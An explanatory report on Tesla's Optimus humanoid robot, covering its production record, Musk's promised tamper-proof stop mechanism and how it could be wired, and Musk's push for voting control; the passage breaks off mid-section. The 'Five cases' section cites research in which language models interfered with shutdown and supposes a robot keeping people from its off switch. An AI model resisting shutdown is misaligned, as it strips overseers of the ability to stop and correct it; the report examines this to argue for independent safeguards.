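# Elon Musk and Tesla on the safety and control of Optimus humanoid robots

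## What Optimus is and how far it has got

Optimus is a general-purpose humanoid robot that Tesla, the American electric car maker, has been developing since 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build millions of them. In 2022 he made two promises about keeping the robots under control: each would have a stop mechanism that nobody could change remotely, and Tesla's shareholders could remove him if he went wrong.

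The two promises address different dangers. A stop built into the robot helps if it malfunctions and someone nearby needs to halt it, while a say over who runs Tesla helps if the robots work as intended but the people in charge misuse them. Musk has since moved away from the second promise. In October 2025 he said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it.

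The urgency of both dangers depends on how many robots exist and what they can do without a person controlling them. Tesla has published little on either question.

### The machine and its connections

Musk announced the robot on 19 August 2021 at AI Day, a Tesla technology event. Tesla had no robot to show, and a person in a robot costume danced on stage instead. The company planned a machine of about 173 cm and 57 kg that would take over dull, repetitive or dangerous work. It would run on the AI that Tesla was developing for its self-driving cars. Tesla reasoned that software that turns camera images into steering could be retrained to turn them into walking and grasping movements.

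Tesla showed the first prototypes on 30 September 2022. One walked onto the stage and waved, but a sleeker one could not yet stand, so staff wheeled it out on a support. A second generation followed in December 2023. Its hands had 11 degrees of freedom (independent directions in which the joints can move), and in November 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22. Musk has put the eventual price at $20,000 to $30,000.

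Optimus's connection to the outside world matters as much for control as its body does, because a distant party can act through it. In April 2026 Musk said that Optimus needs enough intelligence on board to keep doing useful things when it loses its connection, much as a Tesla car keeps driving without a phone signal. It will need Wi-Fi or a cellular link to converse at the level of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. So Optimus is designed to be able to act alone, but it will usually be online.

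The first is to change the software through an over-the-air update, which the maker sends to a machine wirelessly. Tesla's cars already receive these updates, which can slightly change how a car brakes or steers overnight. With a large fleet of robots, Tesla could use updates to correct a dangerous fault in every unit within days. But anyone who controls the updates, legitimately or by hacking, can also change how every unit behaves. This is why Musk promised a stop mechanism that updates could not change.

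A person at a distance can also control the robot's movements directly, which is called teleoperation. The operator typically wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, while sensors track the operator's arms and fingers so that the robot can copy them. Engineers have good reason to do this, because the AI can later learn the same movements from a recording of each session. However, onlookers may be unable to tell whether a robot is copying a hidden person or choosing its own movements.

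### The factories and the forecast for 2027

Tesla builds Optimus in Fremont, California, in the space where it made its Model S and Model X cars until early May 2026. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk told investors on 21 October that Tesla had installed most of a line designed for 1 million robots a year. Reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least another year because parts of the design are still changing. Musk had said in April that increasing production was difficult because the robot has some 10,000 unique parts, none of them previously mass-produced, and output can rise only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" allows (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026).

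A second line, at Tesla's plant near Austin, Texas, is meant to eventually make 10 million robots a year. In April Musk expected production there to start around the summer of 2027, and by December construction had begun. Tesla delivered about 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026. At full capacity, the Fremont line would make roughly half as many robots as Tesla now sells cars, and the Texas line about five times as many.

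In his latest forecast, at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expects a useful Optimus to be in production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an account of the meeting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the first outside customers should get robots around the end of 2027. They would use them for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, and homes would follow as output grows. Musk thinks the robots could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue.

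Musk's forecast, reported in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026), did not include a number of robots. The "at scale" in the headline could therefore mean a thousand robots a week or twenty thousand.

Two other items from the meeting are relevant to who will control the robots. Shareholders re-elected Musk as a director, and Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said merger talks with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, were progressing but had not produced an agreement.

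Before the robots can be useful they need training data, and Tesla has far less of it for Optimus than for driving. Its cars collect recordings on the road every day, whereas no comparable fleet of robots exists. Musk's answer is what he calls the Optimus Academy. Tesla would build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, reported. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets out the sequence:

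- The robots start from human examples: they watch factory staff at work, and the AI also trains on demonstrations by specialist data-collection teams and on internet videos of people handling things.
- They then attempt tasks themselves, in real rooms and in simulation, and the AI learns from which attempts succeed and which fail.

Tesla therefore has to build thousands of robots that cannot yet do much to train them to do more. If the plan holds, Tesla alone will own and control the first large fleet of Optimus robots, well before any customer owns one.

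### How many robots exist, and what they do

Nobody outside Tesla has a reliable count of Optimus robots. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, Tesla announced the first production-quality robots but, as 易 notes, gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. It also left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

The closest thing to a count is a production rate reported by The Information, a technology news site, and summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla went from building a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, and managers hoped to have a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. At a steady 300 a week from the start of September, Tesla would have added about 4,000 robots by early December. This is only a guess, and the total could be well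 below that because The Information also reported fragile hands, misaligned parts on the line and suppliers who could not keep up quality at volume.

Tesla uses most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, not productive work. It programs the ones in its factories for particular tasks and keeps them under supervision in tightly controlled areas. Their AI cannot yet apply a skill to tasks or settings it has not met in training. Tesla intends to sell a different model, which must first pass stricter durability tests.

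Musk's own list of unsolved problems is much the same. On the October call he named the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, which includes making sure that a robot does not wear out after a month of use. The hand is the worst of it: the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and yet survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they do not heal. (Some roboticists doubt the humanoid form altogether, but Tesla's difficulties here are more ordinary ones.)

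There is no public evidence that any Optimus does varied work unaided. A stop button on today's robots would mostly serve Tesla's own staff, in rooms where a supervisor is already watching.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Musk's date for 2027 has a history behind it.

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production ready by 2023 | No production; Tesla showed a new prototype in December 2023 |
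| June 2024 | Over 1,000 robots at work in Tesla's plants in 2025 | No robots in material use there by January 2026 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots, perhaps 10,000, built in 2025 | Hundreds, or at most about 1,000, by the autumn |
| April 2026 | Production starts at Fremont in late July or August 2026 | Roughly met: several hundred a week in August |
| December 2026 | A useful robot in production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Still open |

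Musk gave more than one figure for how many Optimus robots Tesla would build in 2025. Electrek gives his target as "roughly 10,000", while Fortune (2025) reported an aim of several thousand from the same January call. Tesla's internal goal was 5,000. Quartz, citing The Information, put actual output in the "hundreds" at a time when Musk had already moved the next model's production to the following year. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported a more specific figure of close to 1,000 robots by the end of May 2025, after which Tesla paused production to revise the hardware. The two counts are compatible, and by either one Tesla fell far short of even its internal goal.

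Optimus fell further behind schedule in doing useful work than in production. In January 2025, Musk was confident that the robots built that year would be doing useful things by the end of it. Twelve months later, he said Optimus was still in research and development. It had done some basic tasks, he said, but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" (Electrek, 2026).

Musk's one roughly accurate forecast was made three or four months ahead and was about the start of a production line. The forecasts that missed were made further ahead, or were about how many robots there would be and how useful they would be. Both are true of the forecast for late 2027. However, Tesla now has a factory line that produces robots every week, which it did not have when Musk made the earlier predictions. This makes a large number of robots by the end of 2027 fairly believable, but it is much weaker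 evidence that they will be able to work on their own.

### Who was moving the robot?

Tesla's demonstrations help less with that question than they should, because in several of them a person controlled, or seemed to control, the robot. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame making the same movements as the robot's. Some competitors then began labeling their own videos to show that no operator was involved.

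The larger episode came in October 2024 at "We, Robot", a Tesla event where Optimus robots mingled with guests. Many visitors were impressed. It then emerged that the robots had relied mainly on remote operators to interact with the crowd, and critics faulted Tesla for not making this plain. The event showed that the robot's body could perform a range of movements among people when a human chose them. It also showed that Tesla could operate several robots remotely in a public place, which matters for concerns about misuse. But it gave little evidence of what the AI could or could not do on its own.

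In December 2025 an Optimus robot fell over at a Tesla event in Miami. A video shows it raising both hands to its head, as if pulling off a headset, and then toppling backwards. The natural explanation is that an operator took off the headset while the robot was still copying their movements. The video is good evidence that a person was controlling the robot at that moment, because it is hard to see why software would produce that gesture. It is weaker evidence than an admission, though, and it covers only one robot on one day. It doesn't rule out that other units were acting on their own, or that this one could have done so with different software. Whatever the cause, a robot that heavy is a hazard when it falls near people.

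Both episodes are also getting old. Tesla has since changed the hardware and is still reworking the AI, so the best evidence on the current robots is the September 2026 finding that they do not generalise, which rests on one news site's reporting. In October Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. After the shirt-folding video, another video from Tesla will not persuade many sceptics unless outsiders pick the tasks and can check that no operator is standing by.

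## The off switch: how a stop that Tesla cannot change would work

When Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, he said it would be slow and weak enough that people could run away from it and most likely overpower it, a remark Quartz quoted the following spring. Limits on speed and strength protect people without anyone having to press a button. If the motors and gears set those limits, the limits hold whatever software the robot runs, but if they are only numbers in the code, an update can raise them. They also protect some people much better than others. In 2022 Musk put the robot's pace at about walking speed, which is slow enough for a healthy adult to outrun but too fast for a toddler.

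In April 2022 Musk added a way to stop the robot. He described it four times over the next eighteen months, and the descriptions differ.

### Who may stop the robot

Musk first described the stop in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at Tesla's Texas factory on 6 April 2022 (TEDxTallinn's *A future worth getting excited about* gives the date). They had been discussing Optimus as a household robot that could tidy up and play catch with the children. Musk said that Tesla would have to be careful to avoid a dystopia, and that each robot should carry a "localized ROM chip" that Tesla could not change with an over-the-air update. ROM is read-only memory, whose contents are fixed at manufacture. If "anyone" said stop, the robot would stop. The word "anyone" appears in both a transcript of the interview, *Elon Musk*, and the quotation in Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid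 robot production and price*, so it is probably not a transcription error.

At AI Day on 30 September 2022, Musk said Tesla wanted to be careful not to "go down the Terminator path". According to AFP's report *No Terminator* (2022), he also said that Tesla was building in safeguards, including a stop button that nobody could tamper with. The wording about the button is AFP's paraphrase, and it leaves open who may press the button and whether an update from Tesla would count as tampering. Musk presented the button alongside his other safeguard, the shareholders' power over him.

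In September 2023 Tesla released a video of Optimus sorting blocks and holding yoga poses, and Musk posted on X about stopping the robot. According to the paraphrase of his post in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress*, the owner could pause the robot or turn it off with a remote control, a phone or a switch, and Tesla could not override that decision.

A few weeks later, on Tesla's earnings call for the third quarter of 2023, Musk returned to the subject while discussing how to avoid a "terminator outcome". According to Insider Monkey's transcript, he promised that "anyone will be able to shut it off locally" and that a software update could not change this. He added that it "has to be hard-coded".

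Musk first said that anyone could stop the robot, then didn't specify who could, then said the owner could, and finally said again that anyone could. He may not have meant anything by the changes, but they matter a great deal to a visitor, a cleaner or a neighbour's child, who won't have the owner's phone.

Musk's promise about Tesla's own power over the stop also changed. In the TED interview and on the 2023 call, he said Tesla would be unable to change the stop function. In the X post, as paraphrased, he said Tesla would be unable to override a stop once the owner had ordered it. Tesla could keep the second promise and still weaken the stop function in its next update.

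All four statements were also about the future. Musk told Anderson that features such as the chip and the voice command were going to be important, though Quartz described him as already implementing them.

### From the command to the motors

A ROM chip guarantees less than it may seem to. It keeps one set of instructions the same, but the robot stops only if the command reaches those instructions and their output reaches the motors. Every step in between has to be out of reach of updates:

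1. Someone gives the command. A spoken "stop" needs a microphone, a phone or remote control needs a radio receiver in the robot, and a button needs only a pair of metal contacts. If the microphone or receiver is connected only to the robot's main computer, software on that computer can ignore the command.
2. The robot recognises the command. A button needs no recognition, but speech does. The obvious place to do it is the main AI, which Tesla will keep updating. A voice stop that Tesla cannot change therefore needs its own microphone and a small word detector stored on the ROM chip, similar to the ones that let a phone wake up when it hears a set phrase.
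3. The fixed logic responds. It has a single rule: on a valid command, halt. It should have its own processor and power supply, because a rule in read-only memory does nothing if other software can prevent the processor from running it. The 2022 prototype ran on a Tesla system-on-a-chip, a component that combines many functions, and had Wi-Fi and cellular connections, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Reveals Optimus Robot at AI Day*. A stop function inside that component would share it with the software it is meant to overrule.
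4. The motors lose power, or the robot halts in a controlled way. The fixed logic has to operate a switch in the motors' power supply. If it can only send the main computer a request to stop, the promise fails here.
5. The robot stays stopped. Only a deliberate action by a person at the robot should start it again, or else software could restart it a second later.

The button is by far the easiest of the three to make unchangeable. Designers of industrial machines usually wire an emergency stop so that the machine can run only while the circuit is intact, so a broken wire also stops it. A phone is the weakest choice because Tesla can update the app, but it makes sense as a convenience for the owner in addition to a button.

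Voice is the hardest case because the word detector may make mistakes that Tesla couldn't correct with a software update. Suppose it mishears something as "stop" once in every 1,000 hours of work. A million robots working ten hours a day would then make about 10,000 unwanted stops a day, and Tesla could fix the fault only by replacing a chip in every robot. Tesla would therefore have a strong reason to keep a way to correct the detector remotely, which would break the promise that it cannot change the stop.

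A local stop matters more for Optimus than for a machine that depends on a server, because Optimus is meant to keep working without a connection. Switching off the Wi-Fi will not stop it, and a command from Tesla may never arrive. People also cannot just wait for the battery to run down. The 2022 prototype carried 2.3 kilowatt-hours, which Tesla thought was enough for about a full day's work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022).

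### A standing robot that loses power

Cutting the power is usually the safe way to stop a machine bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and falls without it.

That fall would release roughly 500 joules (57 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m), about as much as a 25 kg bag of cement dropped from two metres. This assumes the robot's centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the floor, a reasonable guess for its height. Someone standing next to the robot would take only part of that energy, because the floor and the friction in the joints absorb the rest. But if the legs stay stiff and the robot topples like a plank, its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). From a slight lean, the fall takes little more than a second.

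People will often be that close. The robot that fell over in Miami in December 2025 was handing out water bottles (Fortune, 2025). At AI Day in 2022, Tesla's engineers explained how they wanted Optimus to survive a fall with only superficial damage, but IEEE Spectrum pointed out that they did not mention the safety of anyone standing beside it.

The hands pose a smaller version of the same problem. In the 2022 design, cables closed the fingers and springs opened them. Without power the springs would tend to open the hand, which helps someone whose arm is caught in it but also drops whatever the robot is carrying. (Tesla has since redesigned the hand.)

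The alternative is a controlled halt, in which the robot stops walking and crouches before it loses power. If crouching lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 m, the remaining fall releases about 220 joules, less than half as much as a fall from standing. However, the robot needs its sensors, motors and balance software to crouch without falling, and Tesla will want to keep updating that software. A controlled halt therefore relies on code that Tesla can change, whereas a power cut can be made almost impossible to alter but drops the robot.

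A timer would remove most of this conflict. On a stop command, the fixed chip would signal the main computer to make the robot crouch, then cut the power two seconds later regardless of what the computer had done. Harmful or broken software could control the robot for those two seconds, long enough to walk almost three metres. The delay therefore adds risk, but for most accidents it is probably better than an immediate collapse.

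Safety engineers already distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power at once, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop of one of these kinds. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised it in 2025 and added cybersecurity requirements where a security failure could affect safety. But the standard mainly covers robot arms, which do not have to balance, and the work areas around them. It also does not require a stop that the manufacturer itself cannot change, which is the unusual part of Musk's promise.

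ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still a draft in 2025. It will cover industrial settings, so it will not settle what a robot in someone's kitchen should do. Standards like these are also voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Musk might agree that such standards are not enough. Just after describing the ROM chip to Anderson, he said there should be a regulatory agency for AI.

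### Five cases

Even if Tesla builds the stop as Musk described it, with no step that an update can change, how much it helps will depend on what has gone wrong.

| Case | Does a local stop help? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An accident, such as a robot pinning someone against a shelf | Yes | Someone can reach the button or make themselves heard, and the halt does not add to the injury |
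| A harmful update sent to the whole fleet | Yes, but one robot at a time | There is a person near each robot who notices the problem |
| An order from Tesla that people nearby want to resist | Yes, if anyone may use it | Tesla installed the promised chip, and those people feel free to use it |
| An owner who turns the robot on someone | Only if the victim may use it | The stop obeys anyone, not just the owner |
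| An AI that acts against being stopped | Partly | A person can get to the switch |

Musk's design seems best suited to dealing with a harmful update. The threat is realistic, since security researchers reported flaws in 2025 that could let outsiders take control of robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. But a local stop works only as fast as the people nearby can use it. If a bad update reached a million robots and people quickly stopped 99% of them, 10,000 would still be running.

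A remote stop from Tesla would be faster, at least for robots that are online. It would fit the 2023 post as long as Tesla could only stop robots and never restart one that a person had stopped. It would also create a new danger, because anyone who got hold of the command could halt every connected robot at once, including one helping a frail person down the stairs.

Orders from Tesla are harder to guard against. A ROM chip keeps whatever Tesla put on it at the factory, so it protects people if Tesla later changes its mind, but not if Tesla never installed the promised rule. Tesla could also fit a different chip in the next production run. Owners would have to rely on Tesla's word or an outside inspector to know what the chip contains. For now, the people close enough to press the button are mostly Tesla employees, who may hesitate to stop a robot that is doing what their employer wants.

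Whether anyone can stop the robot, or only its owner, matters most when the owner is malicious. If only the owner's phone or remote control can stop the robot, the victim has no protection. Letting anyone stop it also invites misuse, because a thief could disable a robot that is guarding a building, and a prankster could stop one in the street by shouting at it. A sensible compromise would be to let anyone stop the robot but only the owner restart it. Most wrongful stops would then be just a nuisance, provided the robot crouches before it loses power.

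Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in experiments. A separate circuit would protect against that behaviour because it does not need the AI's cooperation. It would offer less protection with a robot, which could physically keep people away from a button. A voice command or a remote control would help, since both work from a distance. There is no public evidence that the current Optimus could plan such resistance. In the TED interview, Musk accepted that AI might move away from what people collectively want, and said he had no certain answer to that risk.

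### What Tesla has shown

The best public evidence that Optimus has a local stop is a red button on the back of its neck, visible when the robot stretches in the September 2023 video. Tesla Oracle identified it as the power switch, which is plausible, but the video doesn't show what the button disconnects or whether software can bypass it. Its position is also not ideal, because it is about a metre and a half above the floor, out of reach for a small child and awkward to reach for anyone the robot is facing.

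As of December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have published a specification for the stop or publicly demonstrated that it works independently of the robot's software. Musk has also said less about it. He spoke of a "robot army" on the October 2025 earnings call, and in his opening remarks he mentioned safety in an aside: "of course, we make sure Optimus is safe" (AlphaStreet transcript).

Tesla could settle much of the question without revealing anything about its AI. It could give an independent laboratory a few production robots and a wiring diagram. The laboratory could then load any software it likes onto the main computer and check whether the button still stops the robot.

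## Voting control: what Musk asked for and what it would give him

Musk's second safeguard concerned the people who run Tesla, especially himself. At AI Day in 2022, he argued that the public should be able to influence any company that builds humanoid robots. "It's very important that I can't just do what I want," AFP quoted him as saying. He called Tesla's structure ideal for that and told the audience they could fire him if he went crazy.

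Tesla gives every share one vote. Musk held roughly 15% of the shares at the time, so the other shareholders could outvote him.

### From 2022 to the "robot army"

By January 2024 Musk's stake in Tesla had fallen to about 13%, partly because he had sold shares to help pay for Twitter. He wrote on X that he would be uncomfortable expanding AI and robotics at Tesla without about 25% of the votes. Deccan Herald quoted him as saying this would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Without it, he said, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla.

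He repeated the request on Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025. According to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), his fundamental concern was that he could build "this enormous robot army" and then "just be ousted". He said he wanted a strong influence over it, not control. Later in the call he said he needed a voting share in the mid-twenties, "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

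Musk has consistently said that shareholders should be able to remove him, but he has changed his mind about how hard it should be. In 2022 he praised a structure with one vote per share. In 2024 he said he would accept a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. On the 2025 call he said that Tesla had looked for a way to give him such shares and found none, because a company has to create them before it goes public.

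The exception for insanity is also less reassuring than it sounds. If Musk were plainly insane, most shareholders would presumably vote against him whether he held 13% or 25%. The extra votes would matter in a closer dispute, such as one over an order that he thought sensible but 60% of the other shareholders thought dangerous.

### How the 2025 pay award turns targets into votes

Tesla's board granted Musk the 2025 pay award on 3 September 2025, subject to a shareholder vote. It consists of restricted shares that he earns by meeting targets, as Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, explain. In total they would equal about 12% of the company. The award has twelve equal parts, each worth about 1% of Tesla, and to earn one Musk must reach both a valuation target and an operational target:

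- The valuation targets start at $2 trillion and end at $8.5 trillion. Tesla was worth a little over $1.4 trillion when shareholders voted.
- Four of the twelve operational targets concern products: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robots delivered and 1 million robotaxis in service. The other eight are profit targets, up to $400 billion a year before interest, tax and depreciation.

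At the top valuation, 12% of Tesla would be worth about $1 trillion.

Denholm, Tesla's chair, explained in a CNBC interview that Musk can vote a share once he has earned it, but has to wait at least seven and a half years from the grant for its economic value. Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), filed on 27 October, reproduces the interview. If Tesla delivered its millionth robot in 2028 and was worth over $2 trillion, Musk would gain about 1% of the votes that year, but he could not sell the shares until 2033.

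The award does not fit his stated concern very well. He wanted influence in proportion to the danger of being ousted from a company with a huge number of robots, yet only one of the award's twelve targets concerns robots. He could earn eleven parts of the award without delivering a million robots. He could also deliver a million robots and gain no votes if Tesla's valuation stayed below $2 trillion.

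So far, Musk's voting share has grown through an earlier pay package, which Tesla gave him in 2018. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in January 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. Musk has since exercised its options, which raised his share of the votes from 13% to nearly 20%, according to The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk Has Said He Wants 25% Voting Control of Tesla*. In October 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) put the figure at around 22%.

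Musk has probably earned nothing yet from the 2025 award. Tesla was worth $1.68 trillion in early December 2026 (胡, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*), below the first valuation target. If he earns the whole award and sells nothing, his share would be about 29%: (20 + 12) ÷ (100 + 12). That is more than the mid-twenties he asked for.

### How many shareholders it would take to outvote him

Suppose Tesla's other shareholders vote 80% of their shares. If Musk holds 13 of every 100 shares, they cast 69.6 votes and he casts 13, for a total of 82.6. His opponents need more than half of that, or just over 41.3 votes, which is about 59% of the votes that other shareholders cast. If he holds 25%, his opponents need about 71% of the other shareholders' votes.

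| Musk's share of the votes | Share of other votes needed to defeat him by simple majority | Turnout needed among other shares to reach two-thirds of all shares, if everyone opposes him |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (before the 2018 options) | 59% | 77% |
| 20% (roughly his share now) | 66% | 83% |
| 25% (his request in 2024) | 71% | 89% |
| 29% (if he earns the whole 2025 award) | 76% | 94% |

The last column matters because some changes to Tesla's governing documents require a supermajority of two-thirds of all outstanding shares, not just of the votes cast. An unvoted share therefore has the same effect as a vote against. At 80% turnout, Musk can block any such change alone once he holds a sixth of the shares, and he already holds more than that. Electrek (2025) noted that earlier proposals to abolish the supermajority rules had won a majority of votes but never a supermajority. The November 2025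 proposal did not win a majority.

Turnout may be below 80%. In November 2025, about 2.45 billion of some 3.3 billion shares, or roughly 74%, voted or abstained on whether Tesla should invest in Musk's company xAI. The proposal received 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916 million against, but it failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported. A shareholder proposal to restrain Musk would face the same rule.

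Shareholders approved the 2025 pay award on the same day, with 77% in favour according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. If Musk voted all his own shares for it, about 70% of the other votes were also in favour. Opposition among those other votes, about 30%, would have had to double to defeat him even at his old stake of 13%.

For now, Musk is secure mainly because most other shareholders support him. His own votes would matter much more if he lost that support, the situation his 2022 promise was about.

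Two developments could make him harder to outvote without his meeting a single target in the award. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes small investors' shares as the board recommends, as Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reported. Denholm has said that small investors hold over 30% of Tesla. If half of those shares joined the programme and the board backed Musk, defeating him at his present stake would take about 84% of the remaining votes, again at 80% turnout. (If the board turned against him, the same shares would count against him.)

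The other is a merger with SpaceX, which The Motley Fool expects would give Musk still more control. It would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Holders of 20% of the shares already support the merger, so if the terms let Musk's own shares count, it could pass with about 47% of the other votes at 80% turnout. Musk has said the vote "may or may not succeed", Phillips reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Is Nearing a Deal for Tesla* (2026).

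### Index funds and proxy advisers

On the October 2025 call, Musk blamed the risk of being ousted on ISS and Glass Lewis, two proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote. He called them "corporate terrorists". He argued that index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, mostly follow the advisers' recommendations, so if these funds own enough of a company, the advisers control it in practice without owning any of it.

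The vote on Musk's pay is strong evidence against the claim that the two advisers control shareholder votes. Both recommended rejecting the award, and it passed easily. The claim is still partly plausible. An index fund cannot sell Tesla just because it dislikes how Musk runs it, and a fund manager with thousands of companies has little reason to study each vote closely. But the largest index fund managers have their own voting teams.

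Even if Musk is right about index funds, giving him more votes would reduce the weight of their votes without making them vote more carefully. It would also reduce the weight of the votes of every shareholder who had studied the question and disagreed with him.

### The board's case and the objections

In her letter to shareholders in the October filing, Denholm presented the vote as a choice about whether to keep Musk. The award offered him what he valued most, "meaningful voting influence", if he stayed for at least seven and a half years and met the targets. She wrote that without it he might leave, and Tesla could lose much of its value. On CNBC she said the award was "less about compensation and more about the voting influence", and that the board would have given him votes without the pay if it could. She said he wanted enough influence to keep bad things from happening with the AI.

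Under the 2022 safeguard, shareholders were supposed to protect the public from Musk, but Denholm's last point relies on Musk's votes to protect the public from someone else. There is a reasonable case for this, since anyone who took over Tesla would also take over the robots and might be less careful with them than Musk. If he left and built robots at a private company, as he hinted in 2024, Tesla's shareholders would have no say over those robots. But a large block of votes protects Musk just as well when he is the one making the mistake, and Denholm did not explain what would happen then.

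Glass Lewis (2025) objected that the award was "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would reduce other shareholders' portion of the company too much. The board replied that other shareholders would profit first. That is a good answer to the financial concern, because if Tesla's value rose from $1.4 trillion to $8.5 trillion, their shares would be worth more than five times as much even after the dilution. But they would still have a smaller share of the votes, however high the share price rose.

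ISS criticised the size and design of the award and pointed out that it does not explicitly require Musk to spend his time on Tesla rather than his other companies. Denholm replied that Musk could not reach the targets without focusing on Tesla. This is convincing for the $8.5 trillion target but less so for the first part of the award, which would be worth some $20 billion and required Tesla's value to rise by about 40%. Enthusiasm for AI shares could produce much of that rise even if Musk did not focus on Tesla.

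Some large investors objected as well. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the award, citing its size, the dilution and Tesla's dependence on one person. Laura Montoya, the treasurer of New Mexico, whose pension funds own Tesla shares, called it "unconscionable" to offer so much to the world's richest man at a company he had "already badly damaged", according to a news article that Tesla included in another filing. Denholm replied that the award paid for future performance and that he would get nothing if he missed the targets. That answers Montoya better than it answers the Norwegian fund, because an award designed to keep Musk for years deepens Tesla's dependence on him. (The last two parts of the award do require him to help plan for a successor.)

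In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that control that makes a founder hard to remove should expire, because the founder's special ability may fade over the years. Musk's defenders can reply that his case is milder. With one vote per share, he would bear a large part of any loss he caused, and other shareholders would keep the majority of votes. Still, his votes would not expire, and losing money is a weak deterrent if the harm falls mostly on people outside Tesla.

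### From a vote to a robot

Shareholders elect Tesla's directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff who write and send the robots' software. Musk has power over Optimus because he is chief executive. A quarter of the votes would help him keep that job, but if the board dismissed him, his shares would not let him command the robots or update their software.

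The board can dismiss Musk at any time. If it refuses, shareholders have to replace the directors, which is slow. At the time of the 2025 vote, Tesla had nine directors, including Musk's brother Kimbal, each serving a three-year term. Only about three seats come up for election at each annual meeting, so electing a new majority takes two meetings. The last two annual meetings were thirteen months apart.

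In November 2025 shareholders went against the board's advice and backed a proposal to elect every director annually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. Yet in December 2026 Musk, Denholm and fellow director JB Straubel again received three-year terms, as 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026) reported, so Musk does not have to stand for re-election until 2029.

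It is also harder for shareholders to sue than it once was. Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. Tesla set the minimum at the full 3%, which is now worth about $50 billion. Richard Tornetta, whose lawsuit led the Delaware judge to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, owned nine shares. In November 2025 shareholders voted down proposals to limit Tesla's use of such Texas laws. The 3% rule does not stop someone injured by a robot from suing Tesla.

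Shareholder votes are better suited to slow problems than to sudden ones. If Optimus robots kept injuring people, or Tesla refused for years to let outsiders test the local stop, shareholders would have time to organise and elect directors who would change the policy. But they would first have to learn of the problem, and Tesla publishes little about its robots. They could do almost nothing about a single dangerous order, because the next annual meeting might be a year away.

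## Could a robot army concentrate power? The arguments and replies

When Musk told investors in October 2025 that he wanted a strong influence over his "robot army", several commentators immediately objected. Most of them seemed more afraid of Musk owning the robots than of the robots themselves.

### Reactions to the phrase

Jameson Dow argued in Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* (2025) that people must always be able to remove whoever controls an army. In a democracy, the person in command usually gets one vote like everyone else, whereas Musk wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla. Dow also noticed that Musk first said "control" and then changed it to "strong influence", but this is weak evidence because people often correct themselves when speaking live. Dow's more important observation is that Musk had usually justified his wish for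 influence by citing the risks of AI, but on this call he described the danger of losing his job.

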